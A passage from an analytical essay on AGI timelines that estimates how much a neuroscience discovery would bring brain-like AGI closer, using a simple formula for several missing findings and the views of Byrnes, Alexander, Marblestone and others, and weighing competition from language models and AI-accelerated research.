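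The estimate depends on which past advance we choose. The multi-layer network dates from 1967 in Alexander's list. If AGI needs an equally fundamental change, Lindy's law, which uses only the age of the last advance, gives a typical wait of 59 years and a 25% chance within about 20. Alexander thinks the law overestimates the wait because the field has far more researchers than before. That seems plausible for new engineering methods, but more AI researchers don't necessarily speed up experiments on brains.

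His point about scaling applies only to the last part of the lag. The six ideas compared earlier took 10 to 25 years to go from biological finding to first working program. At that rate, a finding published in 2026 would lead to its first working program between 2036 and 2051, and more computing power would not shorten the time it takes someone to work out how a computer could use the finding. The earlier waits may be a poor guide to the present, because few people then read both neuroscience and AI research, and researchers can now test an idea within days.

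Once a working program exists, uptake should be faster than it was for AlexNet. Byrnes once guessed that building the software, the chips and the skilled workforce would take three to six years. He started from the seven years between AlexNet and GPT-2 and shortened that because he expected much of the existing equipment and expertise to carry over. The rapid switch to deep networks after 2012 suggests that people move quickly once they see a convincing result.

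Alexander thinks leading companies won't risk money on alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying out existing proposals. A neuroscience discovery made today might therefore sit unused until language models stall, even if it is correct and the hardware suits it, which would lengthen the uptake time in the rule for arrival dates. Unlike in 1995, however, outsiders could run a fair trial themselves for a few million dollars, if Carlsmith's middle estimate is right.

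### One missing piece or many?

The latest-date rule also applies among the ideas themselves. If brain-like AGI needs several findings, discovering one today brings AGI closer only if that finding would otherwise have arrived last.

Suppose that k findings are missing and that each would arrive at a random moment in the next N years, independently of the others. On average the last one arrives after N × k/(k + 1) years. If somebody supplies one of them now, the last of the remaining k − 1 arrives after N × (k − 1)/k years. The difference is

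average gain = N / (k × (k + 1))

If N is 30 years and only one finding is missing, supplying it brings AGI 15 years closer on average. If two are missing, supplying one of them gains five years. If five are missing, it gains one year, and if ten are missing, about three months. Real findings don't arrive at random or independently, but the formula shows why people who agree that the missing findings will come from neuroscience can disagree about the value of one discovery.

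Byrnes thinks few pieces are missing. He describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated some 100 million times. He argues that the design has to fit into the genome, and that the same brain that evolved on the savannah later invented farming and rockets without redesign. He also expects a "neuroscience overhang", in which some 100,000 existing papers on the brain's details become usable at once when people grasp the broad outline of how it figures things out. If he is right, the discovery that supplies the outline would be worth far more than all the earlier ones. He acknowledges that, for now, dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict one another and no simulation built on them does anything impressive. A simple core could still exist despite decades of failure, since simple ideas can be hard to find, but those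 decades give no reason to expect the outline soon.

Zador, Richards and colleagues also expect neuroscience to supply what AI lacks, but in their 2022 paper they stress the skills that people share with other animals, such as moving through an unpredictable world, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. They propose testing AI by whether an artificial animal can behave like a real one. If those skills depend on many evolved structures, k is large, and steady investment across the field makes more sense than waiting for one breakthrough.

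Adam Marblestone, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, takes a position between these views. In 2016, he and two colleagues proposed that the brain learns by reducing errors, as artificial networks do, but with many measures of error, which vary between brain regions and change as a person grows up. On this view, engineers already have a powerful learning method and need to find out what the brain trains itself to do. Many pieces could be missing. A paper about one circuit probably wouldn't change when AGI arrives, but a project that mapped many brain circuits in one effort might supply a large share of the missing pieces.

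People who think AI need not follow the brain disagree with those who think it should about where to look for new algorithms. According to Alexander, LeCun expects the first AGIs to use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Neither prediction requires a finding about neurons, and the Transformer owed little to neuroscience. The brain proves that an algorithm with its abilities exists, but studying the brain may not be the quickest way to find one.

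A useful discovery would have to become a learning rule that somebody can program. Its first sign might be a small network that learns a new task from far fewer examples than a transformer of the same size, and keeps or widens that advantage as both get larger. This test would separate it from the many interesting facts about the brain that programmers can't implement.

### Language models and AI researchers

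Brain-like AGI is only one possible route, and the first route to succeed sets the date:

AGI = min(brain-like route, language-model route, other routes)

In the earlier example with sufficient computers, a discovery moved brain-like AGI from 2048 to 2033. That would bring AGI only two years closer if language models would otherwise reach it in 2035, and no closer if they would reach it in 2030. So the more confident someone is in language models, the less they should expect a neuroscience discovery to speed up AGI. This doesn't change Byrnes's view, because he believes that language models will never reach AGI, however much their developers add to them. He has acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the answer should become clear fairly soon.

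AI systems may also find the missing ideas themselves. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, and Alexander expects discovery to speed up further as AI systems contribute more. Suppose researchers would find the ideas by 2045 at the present pace, but AI makes the search five times faster from 2028. The remaining 17 years of work would then take about three and a half years, until 2031. A brain discovery that would have saved 15 years of work at the present pace would save only three.

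In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to help find a new method only as tools, like programming libraries and search engines. If he is right, they will speed up the search much less. AI researchers would also have to share chips with the models they are trying to improve. Experiments on living brains are limited by how fast animals learn and develop, no matter how many AI systems need the results.

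AI could make neuroscience more valuable by shortening the wait between a finding and the first program that uses it. Much of what is known about the brain is spread across more papers than one person could read, and a system able to read them all might test their ideas in working programs. The most useful discovery might then be one that neuroscientists published decades ago.
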